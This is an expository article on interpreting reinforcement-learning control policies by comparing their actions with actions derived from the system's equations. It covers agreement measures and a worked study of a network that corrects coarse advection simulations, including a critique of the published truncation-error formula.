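# Interpreting a learned control policy by comparing its actions with a derived optimal action

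## How a learned action is compared with a derived one

A control policy is a rule that maps what a controller observes about a system to the action it takes. When a computer learns the rule by trial and error, the rule is usually a neural network, which outputs actions without explaining them. But for some systems, the equations are simple enough that a person can derive the best action, or at least a defensible one, by hand. Comparing the network's actions with the derived ones helps to show what the network's actions mean. For example, if they closely follow the error that a simulation makes at each step, it is reasonable to read them as error corrections. Researchers have made such comparisons for networks that correct simulations, trade assets, hold a quantum particle in place, play gambling games, reduce drag along a wall and keep a chaotic system chaotic.

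### Reinforcement learning in brief

The method that produces such networks is reinforcement learning, which Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, describes as optimal control for a system whose dynamics are unknown. A heated room will do as an example. The state is everything that determines what the room does next: the temperature of the air and the walls, the weather outside. The observation is the part of the state that the controller receives, perhaps a single thermometer reading. The action is the heater's power. The reward is a number that the designer attaches to each step, here a penalty for being away from the target temperature plus a penalty for burning fuel. The dynamics are the rule that produces the next state,

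$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, e_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $e_t$ a random disturbance such as someone opening a window. The policy maps the observation to the action. Training consists of running the policy, recording the rewards and adjusting the network's weights so that the total goes up. The learner never needs to have $f$ written down.

The optimal action is the one that maximises the expected total reward from the current state onwards. It can differ from the action with the best immediate reward, since heating the room early costs fuel now and saves discomfort later. To make this exact, Recht defines a function $Q(x,a)$: the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $x$ and acting optimally ever after. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, $Q$ satisfies Bellman's equation,

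$$Q(x,a) = R(x,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(f(x,a,e), a')\big],$$

where $R$ is the reward for one step. The optimal action in state $x$ is whichever $a$ makes $Q(x,a)$ largest. Both $R$ and $f$ appear in the equation, so an action is optimal only for a stated reward and stated dynamics. If fuel becomes dearer, the optimal heater setting changes, although the room is the same.

### Why the actions need interpreting

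von Bassewitz, Kaltenbach and Koumoutsakos (2024), in *Closure Discovery for Coarse-Grained Partial Differential Equations Using Grid-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network with 188,163 adjustable weights, which is small by current standards. Nobody can read a control law off that many numbers. This opacity is the starting point of a whole field, and Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers from it. The motives are mostly practical. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) names safety and trust, and argues that explanations stay useful even for a controller with a formal safety guarantee, because users may not accept an outside regulator's guarantee alone.

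The reward that a policy earns is a poor substitute for an explanation of how it works. On an ordinary benchmark, nobody knows the best attainable score. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim et al., 2026) points out that a higher score therefore shows that one method beat another, but not whether both are poor. Even a score close to the maximum would not show how the policy earns it.

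Some methods fit a readable model, called a surrogate, to the network's behaviour. The surrogate may be a decision tree or, in *ORCAID* (2026), a set of rules for continuous actions. Surrogates work even when nobody has the system's equations. But they are fitted to imitate the network, so a close match mainly shows that the fitting succeeded. Saulières also describes a trade-off in which deeper trees imitate the network better but are harder to read. A derived action comes from the system's equations and is not fitted to the network, so if the network's action agrees with it, that is a finding about the network. This comparison requires someone to have the equations and be able to derive the action from them.

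### The procedure

The comparison runs in five steps.

1. Write down the dynamics and the objective. The objective should be the reward that the network was actually trained on, since a reference for some other reward answers some other question.
2. Derive the reference action, the action against which to compare the learned one, as a function of the state. It is best to do this before looking at the network's outputs. An argument that someone constructs afterwards, to fit a pattern already on the screen, has had an easier test to pass.
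3. Evaluate both actions on the same states. Many networks output a probability distribution over actions; for continuous actions the usual choice is to take its mean.
4. Measure the agreement, with the measures defined below.
5. Examine the residual, the learned action minus the reference action, and plot it against the state. A residual that looks like noise suggests imperfect training. If it grows with some variable that the reference leaves out, the network may be using that variable.

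The third step is easy to get wrong because two slightly different policies, left to run on their own, soon drive the system into different states. Comparing their actions at time step 50 then mixes the difference in policy with the difference in state. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, dealt with this problem when they compared the internal states of game-playing networks with those of optimal players. They let the trained network play, recorded its actions and rewards, and fed the same record to the optimal player. The choice of states also affects the result. Frequently visited states show how the network behaves in use, while a uniform grid gives equal weight to states that the network may never have visited in training.

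If the reference heater setting depends on the temperature of the walls but the network receives only the air temperature, the network's setting will differ from the reference even if the network makes the best possible use of its input. Ouerdane and colleagues call the part of the shortfall caused by missing information an information penalty and warn against mistaking it for a failure of learning. The clean remedy is to derive the reference from the same information the network has. In principle, that means replacing the state with a belief state, the probability of each possible state given everything observed so far, and solving for the best action in each belief state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this computation "wildly intractable" in general, though a few problems, including some of the gambling games, have enough structure to allow it.

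### Where a reference action comes from

The most secure source is a solution of the optimality equations. Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, work this out for systems in which the action enters linearly, so that the next state is $f(x) + g(x)a$ plus Gaussian noise (here $f$ stands for the system's own drift), and in which the cost of a step is quadratic in both state and action. They take the lowest attainable future cost from a state to be quadratic too, $Px^2$ plus a constant, insert it in Bellman's equation, differentiate with respect to the action and set the derivative to zero. For a system with one state variable the answer is

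$$a^* = -\frac{\gamma\, g(x)\, P\, f(x)}{R + \gamma\, g(x)^2 P},$$

where $R$ is now the price of effort. The action pushes against the place where the system would drift on its own, and pushes less when effort is expensive. The noise raises the expected cost by a constant and drops out of the action altogether. When $f$ is linear and $g$ constant the whole law is linear in the state, which is the form of one reference that Chaouki, Hardiman and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Deterministic Portfolio Optimization*, used to test trading networks.

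Ibrahim and colleagues reverse the derivation by choosing $P$ first and then constructing dynamics for which it is correct. This gives them test problems with a known answer. Ouerdane and colleagues give a check that works for any candidate, however it was obtained. For each state and action, the check adds the immediate cost to the discounted expected cost afterwards, then subtracts the cost that the candidate assigns to the state. The candidate is optimal if the result is zero for its own action and never negative for any other action.

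For most systems nobody can solve the equations, because the computation required grows very rapidly with the number of state variables. Researchers then use weaker references, and one way to get one is to compute an error that the action should cancel. For example, a simulation on a coarse grid replaces derivatives with differences, which introduces a truncation error at every step. If the action is a correction to the simulation, the correction that removes this error is a natural reference. Von Bassewitz and colleagues report average correlations of 0.70 to 0.82 between this reference and their network's actions.

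The reference action can also come from a physical argument. Turbulence increases the drag on a wall partly by carrying fast fluid down towards it. Opposition control counters this by blowing fluid out of the wall where the flow comes down and sucking it in where the flow goes up. The argument gives a reason to interfere with this mechanism, but it doesn't prove that opposition control is the best way to do so. In *Reinforcement Learning of Control Strategies for Reducing Skin Friction Drag*, Sonoda, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained networks that did better, cutting drag by up to 37%, compared with 23% for opposition control in the same flow.

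A sensitivity calculation uses the equations to work out the effect of a small change in something the controller can adjust. *Restoring Chaos Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vashishtha and Verma, 2019) does this for the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of chaos, at settings where the chaos normally dies out and the system comes to rest. It finds which direction of a small change in one parameter pushes the trajectory away from the resting points. A calculation like this gives the sign of a helpful action but not its size.

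The reference action is guaranteed to be optimal for the stated reward only if it comes from solving the optimality equations. If it does, and it was computed from the same information the network has, a network that departs from it can at best earn the same reward. If the reference was instead derived from error cancellation, physical reasoning or sensitivity, a departure may be a mistake or an improvement, and one has to compare the rewards to find out.

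### Measures of agreement

Let $b_i$ be the reference action and $a_i$ the learned action in the $i$-th of $n$ states. The learned and reference actions have means $m_a$ and $m_b$, standard deviations $s_a$ and $s_b$, and covariance $s_{ab}$, all computed with division by $n$.

The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{s_{ab}}{s_a s_b}.$$

The correlation $r$ lies between -1 and 1, and it equals one of those values when the points $(b_i, a_i)$ fall exactly on any sloping straight line. Doubling every learned action, or adding 5 to each, leaves $r$ unchanged. This is useful when the reference is known only up to a scale factor, but dangerous otherwise. The square of $r$ is the share of the variance in the learned actions that the best-fitting straight line accounts for, so a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% unexplained.

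The regression slope and intercept describe the line itself:

$$\beta = \frac{s_{ab}}{s_b^2}, \qquad \alpha = m_a - \beta m_b.$$

The slope is the average change in the learned action per unit change in the reference. Perfect agreement requires $\beta = 1$, $\alpha = 0$ and $r = 1$. When the reference is itself a numerical estimate, random error in $b_i$ flattens the fitted line and lowers the correlation, so a slope below one may come from noise in the reference rather than from a network whose actions change too little.

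Lin (1989), in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*, proposed a single number for the same purpose. The concordance correlation measures how closely pairs of readings fall on the 45-degree line through the origin:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 s_{ab}}{s_a^2 + s_b^2 + (m_a - m_b)^2}.$$

It equals 1 only if every learned action equals its reference. The manual that VSNi publishes for its statistics package Genstat factors it into $\rho_c = r\,C_b$, with

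$$C_b = \frac{2}{v + 1/v + u^2}, \qquad v = \frac{s_a}{s_b}, \qquad u = \frac{m_a - m_b}{\sqrt{s_a s_b}}.$$

The factor $C_b$ is 1 when the two sets of actions have the same spread and the same mean, and smaller otherwise. Concordance is the correlation multiplied by $C_b$, so it penalizes differences in scale ($v$) and level ($u$).

The mean absolute difference,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_i - b_i|,$$

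is in the units of the action itself, watts for a heater or shares for a trader. It needs no assumption about straight lines, but a value of 0.6 means little until one knows whether typical actions are of size 1 or size 100.

The reward gap is the total reward that the reference earns minus the total that the learned policy earns. Each policy has to run on its own, because the gap is meant to include the consequences of its actions. Ibrahim and colleagues give both policies the same random disturbances, so that neither benefits from easier conditions. If the gap is clearly negative, the reference was not optimal for that reward. Near a smooth optimum, the reward is almost flat, so halving an action error cuts the loss to about a quarter, and a policy can differ visibly from the reference while losing almost no reward. Chaouki and colleagues report both the rewards and the size of the deviation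 from the reference for such a comparison.

When the actions are discrete (buy or sell, left lever or right lever), correlation is often meaningless, and the simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of states in which both policies choose the same action. Many networks choose by estimating the value of each option. *Error whitening* (2026) points out, for a problem with two possible actions, that errors in those estimates do no harm as long as the better action still has the higher estimate. The errors matter near the boundary where the best action switches. An agreement rate of 95% may therefore mean that the network has the boundary almost right, or only that few of the test states were near it.

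If both policies output probabilities, the Kullback-Leibler divergence uses them in full. For a reference that gives action $k$ the probability $p_k$ and a network that gives it $q_k$,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the reference always pulls the left lever and the network pulls it 90% of the time, the divergence is $\log(1/0.9)$, about 0.105. Swapping the two distributions makes the divergence infinite, because the network sometimes pulls a lever that the reference never pulls. For networks that predict the next observation, Mikulik and colleagues sum the divergence over the steps of an episode. For their gambling games, they compare rewards instead, because those games have several optimal policies, and two players who break a tie differently would have a large divergence while earning the same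 reward.

### Five actions, three policies

A small example shows how the measures can give different results. A controller must bring a room back to its target temperature in a single step. The room is $x$ degrees too warm, and the action $a$ shifts the temperature by $a$ degrees. The reward is $-(x+a)^2$, so the optimal action is $-x$. For $x = 2, 1, 0, -1$ and $-2$, the reference actions are $-2, -1, 0, 1$ and $2$.

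For example, one learned policy might output half of each reference action, another might add 1 to each, and a third might learn only the direction of each action and output -1, -1, 0, 1 and 1.

| Learned policy | Correlation | Slope | Intercept | Concordance | Mean absolute difference | Reward gap per room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| One added to each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
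| Direction only | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The halving policy and the shifted policy both correlate perfectly with the derived action, but each has a concordance of only 0.8. In VSNi's formula, the halving policy loses 0.2 through the scale term, with $v = 0.5$, and the shifted policy loses the same amount through the level term, with $u^2 = 0.5$. The slope and the intercept distinguish the two faults. The halving policy is too weak everywhere, while the shifted policy has the right strength but aims one degree too high, which loses twice as much reward.

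The direction-only policy has the smallest loss of the three but also the lowest correlation, so ranking the policies by correlation would put the best one last. Its actions are exactly right for the three middle rooms and fall one degree short at each end, which gives residuals of 1, 0, 0, 0 and -1. Only these residuals show that the controller saturates. The slope of 0.6 is also misleading, because it suggests a uniformly weak controller, much like the halving policy.

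A verbal scale does not help much here. The documentation for the statistics program MedCalc cites one that rates any concordance below 0.90 as poor. All three policies are poor by that standard, and the rating does not show what to fix.

Whether a difference from the derived action is a fault also depends on the objective. If the reward includes a penalty for effort, becoming $-(x+a)^2 - a^2$, the optimal action is $-x/2$ and the halving policy is optimal. If the original reward is kept but its target is raised by one degree, the shifted policy is optimal. A slope of 0.5 can therefore mean that the network learned badly, or that the person deriving the reference left a penalty out of the objective. Even a perfect match would not identify the objective, because different rewards and even different dynamics can share one optimal policy, as *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) notes.

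## A network that corrects a coarse simulation

Simulations of weather, wildfires and fluids divide space into cells, and a large cell leaves out whatever happens inside it. *Scientific machine learning for closure models in multiscale problems* (2025) describes the resulting closure problem, in which a simulation cannot fully prescribe some quantities and processes that affect its accuracy. A closure is a term that compensates for them, and engineers have traditionally chosen it by rules of thumb and by fitting to data. In work presented at a conference in March 2025, Von Bassewitz and colleagues trained a network to learn the closure by reinforcement learning, a method they call Closure-RL. They also derived the correction the network should make for one of their two test equations, so the trained network, the reference action and the measured agreement all come from the same study.

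### Why the coarse simulation smears

Advection is transport by a flow, as when a river carries dye downstream. If $\psi(x,y,t)$ is the concentration of the dye and $(u,v)$ the velocity of the water, then

$$\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial t} + u\,\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial x} + v\,\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial y} = 0.$$

The equation has no diffusion term, so a sharp edge on a patch of dye stays sharp even if the flow stretches or folds the patch.

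Von Bassewitz and colleagues ran a fine and a coarse simulation of this equation on a unit square whose opposite edges join up. They treated the fine simulation as the truth and trained the network to correct the coarse one.

| | Fine simulation | Coarse simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 256 × 256 | 64 × 64 |
| Cell width | 0.0039 | 0.0156 |
| Time step | 0.0035 | 0.0141 |
| Derivatives in space | Central differences | Upwind differences |
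| Steps in time | Fourth-order Runge-Kutta | Forward Euler |

The coarse simulation has 64 times fewer points in space and time together, and its arithmetic is cruder as well. A forward Euler step assumes that the present rate of change will hold for the whole step. An upwind difference estimates the slope at a grid point from that point and its neighbour on the side the flow comes from. In one dimension, with the flow running to the right, the two together give

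$$\psi_i^{n+1} = (1-c)\,\psi_i^n + c\,\psi_{i-1}^n, \qquad c = \frac{u\,\Delta t}{\Delta x},$$

where $i$ numbers the cells, $n$ numbers the steps, and $c$ is the fraction of a cell that the flow crosses in one step.

Each step therefore replaces every value with a weighted average of itself and its upstream neighbour. Suppose $c$ is one half and a single cell holds dye at concentration 1. After one step two cells hold 0.5 each, and after two steps three cells hold 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. After 50 steps the centre of the dye has correctly moved 25 cells, but the highest concentration is about 0.11, whereas the true solution would still have a single cell at 1.

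A Taylor expansion shows the truncation error that the upwind difference makes at each step:

$$\frac{\psi_i - \psi_{i-1}}{\Delta x} = \frac{\partial\psi}{\partial x} - \frac{\Delta x}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2\psi}{\partial x^2} + \dots$$

The leading error is proportional to the second derivative, as a real diffusion term is, so the coarse run looks as if the equation had extra diffusion. The forward Euler step leaves a similar error, in which half the time step multiplies the second derivative in time.

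Because the error acts like diffusion, an obvious remedy is to add diffusion with the opposite sign. According to *Learned discretizations for passive scalar advection in a 2-D turbulent flow* (2020), one of the earliest algorithms to do so used a fixed, subjectively chosen coefficient of 1/8. Researchers later accepted that the correction should depend on the velocity and on how finely the field varies. The same paper reports that having a network set the coefficients worked, but not quite as well as having a network set the difference formulas themselves. In Closure-RL, the network outputs a number for each grid point, and nothing in its design requires the resulting correction to be anti-diffusive.

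### The policy and its training

A single convolutional network acts as the policy at all 4,096 points of the coarse grid. Its design comes from other researchers' work on restoring noisy images. The network takes the current concentration and the two components of the velocity as input and computes the action through seven layers of small filters. The spacing of the filters limits the action at each point to depending on the 33 × 33 patch around it, which is still more than a quarter of the domain. Because the same weights apply everywhere, one simulated step provides experience from thousands of points.

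Before each coarse step, the program subtracts the action $A^n$ from the concentration:

$$\psi^{n+1} = G(\psi^n - A^n),$$

where $G$ stands for one upwind, forward Euler step with the given velocities. The reward at a point is the amount by which the correction reduces the squared error there, measured against the fine simulation. A correction in the wrong direction earns a negative reward. During training the program draws each action at random from the distribution that the network outputs, so that the policy tries different corrections, and afterwards it uses the mean.

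Von Bassewitz and colleagues used handwritten digits from the standard MNIST image collection as the initial dye patterns. Each training flow combined one to four families of vortices with a uniform drift in a random direction. Training ran for 2,000 rounds of 1,000 steps each and took about eight hours on one Nvidia A100 processor. The researchers kept the version of the policy with the smallest error after 50 steps. They also tried penalizing changes in the total amount of dye, which advection should conserve, but this made no useful difference. The error fell by 52% with the penalty and by 53% without it.

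The network learns only from rewards for bringing the coarse simulation closer to the fine run. Training doesn't require the solver's derivatives, and the network is never given the truncation error or a formula for it. Any resemblance between its actions and the truncation error is therefore learned.

### Deriving the best correction

The derivation starts from the exact solution, sampled at the coarse grid points. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the coarse scheme's version of the left-hand side of the advection equation. The exact solution makes the true left-hand side zero, but it does not make $\mathcal{M}$ zero, because $\mathcal{M}$ contains differences instead of derivatives. The truncation error $\epsilon^n$ is the amount that has to be added:

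$$\mathcal{M}(\psi^n) + \epsilon^n = 0.$$

Writing out the forward Euler difference in time and the upwind differences $D_x$ and $D_y$ in space gives

$$\frac{\psi^{n+1} - \psi^n}{\Delta t} + u\,D_x\psi^n + v\,D_y\psi^n + \epsilon^n = 0.$$

Solving for the next state,

$$\psi^{n+1} = \psi^n - \Delta t\,(u\,D_x\psi^n + v\,D_y\psi^n) - \Delta t\,\epsilon^n = G(\psi^n) - \Delta t\,\epsilon^n.$$

So an ordinary coarse step followed by subtracting $\Delta t\,\epsilon^n$ would reproduce the exact solution.

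Closure-RL makes its correction before the step, however, and the formula has to be shifted to match. Let $\phi^{n+1} = \psi^{n+1} + \Delta t\,\epsilon^n$, which is the field as it stands after the coarse step and before the correction. The previous line then says that $\phi^{n+1} = G(\psi^n)$. The definition of $\phi$, applied one step earlier, says that $\psi^n = \phi^n - \Delta t\,\epsilon^{n-1}$. Putting the second into the first,

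$$\phi^{n+1} = G(\phi^n - \Delta t\,\epsilon^{n-1}).$$

This has the same form as the rule by which the policy acts, and comparing the two gives the reference action:

$$A^{n*} = \Delta t\,\epsilon^{n-1}.$$

The best correction at a step is the time step multiplied by the previous step's truncation error. Von Bassewitz and colleagues call this action theoretically optimal, in the sense that it would keep the simulation exact. They derive this reference action by cancelling the error, without using the reward or the discount factor, so it is not a solution of Bellman's equation.

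The formula cannot simply replace the network, because $\epsilon$ depends on the exact solution. Many different smooth fields match the 4,096 numbers in a coarse state but curve differently between them, so each would have its own truncation error. *Solver-in-the-Loop* (2020), which trained networks to add corrections to coarse solvers, notes that practical schemes generally have no closed-form expression for their truncation errors. *Physics-based Deep Learning* (2021) observes, however, that these errors often have regular, repeating structures, and a network can learn those.

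To get numbers for the comparison, von Bassewitz and colleagues kept only the leading terms of the error:

$$\epsilon^n \approx \frac{\Delta t}{2}\,\psi_{tt}^n + |u|\,\frac{\Delta x}{2}\,\psi_{xx}^n + |v|\,\frac{\Delta y}{2}\,\psi_{yy}^n,$$

where the double subscripts mean second derivatives. This is the formula as they print it, although a Taylor expansion gives the first term a minus sign. They estimated each derivative from neighbouring values, for example

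$$\psi_{xx} \approx \frac{\psi_{i+1} - 2\psi_i + \psi_{i-1}}{\Delta x^2}.$$

The neglected terms shrink with the square of the cell width and the time step. They are small where the concentration varies gently and larger at the edge of a pen stroke.

The network receives only the current step, but it has enough information to estimate the second derivative of the concentration in time, $\psi_{tt}$. It also receives the velocities, and the advection equation relates changes in time to changes in space. If the velocity is steady, then $\psi_t = -(u\,\psi_x + v\,\psi_y)$, and applying the same rule again gives $\psi_{tt}$ in terms of slopes and curvatures within the patch. Von Bassewitz and colleagues make the same argument in words.

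### How closely the actions follow it

For each of 100 samples, they computed the Pearson correlation, over the grid, between the network's mean action and the estimated reference. They did this for four combinations of image and flow. The new images showed clothing and came from Fashion-MNIST. The new flows were single large vortices of varying strength, built from a different formula than the training flows. The table gives the average correlations with their standard deviations, and the average percentage error relative to the fine run after 50 steps in 100 separate simulations.

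| Flow | Image | Correlation | Error, coarse run | Error, higher-order scheme | Error, Closure-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training type | Digits | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 3.13 | 1.90 | 1.46 |
| Training type | Clothing | 0.70 ± 0.08 | 3.23 | 2.27 | 2.12 |
| New type | Digits | 0.82 ± 0.03 | 3.82 | 2.28 | 1.58 |
| New type | Clothing | 0.72 ± 0.08 | 3.12 | 2.23 | 2.04 |

They also show one example in side-by-side pictures of the concentration, the actions and the estimated reference, and in a scatter plot of actions against reference. They interpret the plot as showing a strong linear relationship. They compute their correlations with $-\Delta t\,\epsilon^{n-1}$, which has the opposite sign to the action they derived. This is presumably a slip in notation, since the corrections do reduce the error.

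Changing the flow made almost no difference to the correlation, while changing the image lowered it by 0.10 to 0.12. This is some evidence that the network learned how the correction depends on velocity, rather than just memorising corrections for familiar vortices.

The errors follow the same pattern. Compared with the uncorrected coarse run, Closure-RL cut the error by 53% and 58% on digits but by only 34% and 36% on clothing. Results from the higher-order scheme suggest that this drop is not entirely due to the clothing images being unfamiliar, and that they are partly just harder to correct on a coarse grid, whatever the method. That scheme runs on the same 64 × 64 grid with the order of accuracy of the fine simulation and involves no training, yet its advantage over the coarse run also shrank, from about 40% on digits to about 30% on clothing.

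Closure-RL had a lower average error than the higher-order scheme in all four combinations, although on clothing the difference was at most 0.19 percentage points, with standard deviations of 0.5 or more across simulations. Von Bassewitz and colleagues conclude that the learned corrections emulate a higher-order scheme. The errors alone would not support this conclusion, since a network could reduce the error in a different way, such as by sharpening anything that looks like a pen stroke. The correlations make the conclusion more plausible because they relate the individual actions to the error that a higher-order scheme removes.

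The policy was trained on runs of up to 100 steps, but it still reduced the error throughout runs of 400. It took 2.7 milliseconds per step, compared with 90 for the fine simulation. The higher-order scheme took only about 1 millisecond, though, so someone who just wanted a better advection code would get much of the benefit by changing the scheme. For advection, the experiment is useful mainly because a person can work out what the network should be doing.

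### Where the comparison stops

The second test equation was the two-dimensional Burgers' equation, in which the fluid carries its own velocity along while viscosity smooths it. Both simulations used upwind differences and forward Euler steps, one on a 150 × 150 grid and the other on a 30 × 30 grid, so the network had to correct only the error caused by the coarser grid. The network reduced the error by up to 80% during the first 100 steps, and the average number of steps before the error reached 10% rose by two orders of magnitude.

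Von Bassewitz and colleagues derived no reference action for this equation and report no correlation. The closest they come is reporting that training improved when they multiplied the network's output by the time step, a factor that also appears in the derived advection correction. This is consistent with error correction, but it concerns only the scale of the corrections and doesn't show which points receive which correction.

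A reference would also be harder to derive here. The fine velocities were averaged over blocks of 5 × 5 cells before the two runs were compared. Burgers' equation multiplies the velocity by its own slope, and the average of a product is not the product of the averages. Part of the required correction therefore depends on detail inside the blocks that the coarse field no longer contains. Second derivatives of the coarse field would capture the smearing but miss at least some of this part of the correction.

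Another group has since tried the method on other simulators, with mixed results. Gao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Flipping the Coins*, used Closure-RL as one of twelve baselines for training simulators that contain abrupt switches. On a model of a wave of depolarisation spreading through brain tissue, it reduced the error in arrival times from 13.5% to 1.05%, slightly better than any other baseline. On a detonation wave it failed to train, with an error of 13.4% against 13.6% for an untrained network. They compared only errors for Closure-RL, so it isn't known whether the successful policy's actions resembled a truncation error.

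### Manufactured solutions

Closure-RL needs a fine simulation to compute its rewards, and in the advection experiment 71% of the running time went on producing it. Heimbach, Karnakov and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Closures for Underresolved Partial Differential Equations using Synthetic Data*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original study, removed this cost with the method of manufactured solutions. The idea is to choose the solution first and then find the equation that it solves. In one dimension, Burgers' equation with a forcing term $\mathcal{L}$ is

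$$\psi_t + \psi\,\psi_x - \nu\,\psi_{xx} = \mathcal{L},$$

where $\nu$ is the viscosity. Choosing $\psi = t\cos x$ and substituting it gives

$$\mathcal{L} = \cos x - t^2\cos x\,\sin x + \nu\,t\cos x.$$

With that forcing, $t\cos x$ is the exact solution, and any error in a numerical run comes from the numerical method. The actual training solutions were random combinations of sines and cosines.

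Heimbach and colleagues also changed the policy's observation to include the last two coarse states and the forcing. The program now adds the action after the coarse step instead of subtracting it before the step, and the reward is the resulting drop in squared error against the exact solution. They then tested the policies on new forced problems and on the equations without forcing, which training had not included.

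For the one-dimensional Burgers' equation, the median reduction in squared error stayed above 80% on forced problems and was about 80% over the whole run on unforced ones. In two dimensions, it stayed above 60% with forcing and above 40% without. For advection, it was between 40% and 80% with forcing and above 40% without, though the unforced results varied so much that the corrected and uncorrected runs overlapped. These percentages look better than the earlier ones partly because they measure squared error, which falls by 75% when every error is halved.

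The follow-up reports errors only and does not compare the actions with a derived reference. This is a missed opportunity, because the manufactured solution makes an exact reference available. Let $S(\psi^n)$ be the exact solution at step $n$, sampled on the coarse grid, and let $F$ be one coarse step including the forcing. The correction that would take one exact state to the next is

$$A^{n*} = S(\psi^{n+1}) - F(S(\psi^n)).$$

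Every quantity on the right is known, so nobody has to estimate a second derivative or neglect a higher-order term.

An exact reference would also show how accurate the estimated one is. Suppose a sine wave has two full periods across 64 cells, and forcing holds it steady against a constant one-dimensional flow. The exact correction is then mostly a multiple of the sine, plus a small cosine part from the higher-order terms, while the estimate from second derivatives contains only the sine. The two have a correlation of about 0.998, so if a network's actions had a correlation of 0.8 with the estimate on such a smooth problem, error in the estimate could not explain the shortfall.

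The reference above cancels the error of a single step, but a real run also accumulates error as it drifts away from the exact solution. The action $S(\psi^{n+1}) - F(\tilde\psi^n)$, where $\tilde\psi^n$ is the actual coarse state, removes the accumulated error as well and earns the largest immediate reward. Neither action necessarily earns the largest total reward, because Heimbach and colleagues gave later rewards the same weight as early ones, and the squaring in the reward favours large corrections. If ten errors of size 1 build up at one point, removing them together earns 100, while removing each as it arises earns 10 in total. Training runs ended when the error grew too large, which limited what a policy could gain by waiting, and the low errors throughout the tests suggest that the trained policies did not wait for long. Plotting their actions against both exact references would show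 how much of the accumulated error they try to remove at each step.

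## What the coarse-simulation correlations do and do not show

Von Bassewitz and colleagues report average correlations of 0.70 to 0.82, which make it plausible that their network corrects truncation error. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the reference action is correct and whether a network doing something else would have produced similar correlations. Both questions are easiest to work through in one dimension, with a flow of constant speed.

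### The truncation error in one dimension

Let the flow run to the right at speed $u$, with $c = u\,\Delta t/\Delta x$ as before. Putting the exact solution into the coarse scheme and expanding each difference in a Taylor series gives

$$\frac{\psi_i^{n+1}-\psi_i^n}{\Delta t} + u\,\frac{\psi_i^n-\psi_{i-1}^n}{\Delta x} = \underbrace{\psi_t + u\,\psi_x}_{=\,0} + \frac{\Delta t}{2}\,\psi_{tt} - \frac{u\,\Delta x}{2}\,\psi_{xx} + \dots$$

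The truncation error $\epsilon$ cancels the last two terms, so

$$\epsilon \approx \frac{u\,\Delta x}{2}\,\psi_{xx} - \frac{\Delta t}{2}\,\psi_{tt}.$$

The two terms have opposite signs. The upwind difference smears the dye, while the forward Euler step sharpens it slightly, and the sharpening undoes part of the smearing. At constant speed the advection equation implies $\psi_{tt} = u^2\psi_{xx}$, and the correction becomes

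$$\Delta t\,\epsilon \approx \frac{c\,(1-c)}{2}\,\Delta x^2\,\psi_{xx}.$$

This is a textbook result. *A finite difference method for piecewise deterministic Markov processes* obtains the same opposite signs and factor $1-c$, and *Stability theory for some scalar finite difference schemes* (2020) shows that factor multiplying the leading error of the same scheme. *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms* (2015) adds that the diffusion coefficient turns negative when $c$ exceeds 1, which makes the scheme unstable.

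The formula that von Bassewitz and colleagues print adds the two terms instead of subtracting one from the other. In one dimension it gives

$$\frac{c\,(1+c)}{2}\,\Delta x^2\,\psi_{xx}.$$

The printed formula can't be right, as the case $c = 1$ shows. The flow then crosses exactly one cell per step, so the upwind scheme copies each value to the next cell and there is no error to correct. The factor $1-c$ is zero, as it should be, but the printed formula still gives a correction of $\Delta x^2\psi_{xx}$.

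### A wave that shrinks

Take a grid spacing of 1/64, a speed of 0.5 and $c = 0.45$, which makes the time step about 0.0141, as in the study. Let the dye form a sine wave with four periods across the domain, so that each period covers 16 cells. One coarse step multiplies the amplitude by

$$\sqrt{1 - 2c(1-c)\left(1-\cos\tfrac{\pi}{8}\right)} \approx 0.981,$$

a loss of 1.9%. The wave also falls slightly behind the true one, but the amplitude is enough for the comparison. Here is what happens to it over 50 steps if a program applies different corrections at every step.

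| Correction | Effect on amplitude per step | Amplitude after 50 steps | Correlation with the $(1-c)$ correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.38 | – |
| Factor $1-c$ | +1.9% | 0.97 | 1 |
| Factor $1+c$ | +5.0% | 4.3 | 1 |
| Factor $1-c$, opposite sign | −1.9% | 0.15 | −1 |

The correction with the factor $1-c$ nearly preserves the wave, while the one with $1+c$ makes it more than four times too high. Yet the two corrections correlate perfectly, because each is a fixed multiple of the same second derivative. A network that had learned exactly the right correction for this wave would therefore have a correlation of 1 with either formula.

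The slope would tell them apart. Against the printed formula, a network with the right correction would have a slope of $0.55/1.45$, or 0.38, and a concordance of 0.66. Von Bassewitz and colleagues report neither the slope nor the concordance. Their scatter plot runs from −0.01 to 0.01 on both axes, so in that one example the actions and the reference are of the same order of magnitude, but a factor of 2.6 would be easy to miss without a fitted line.

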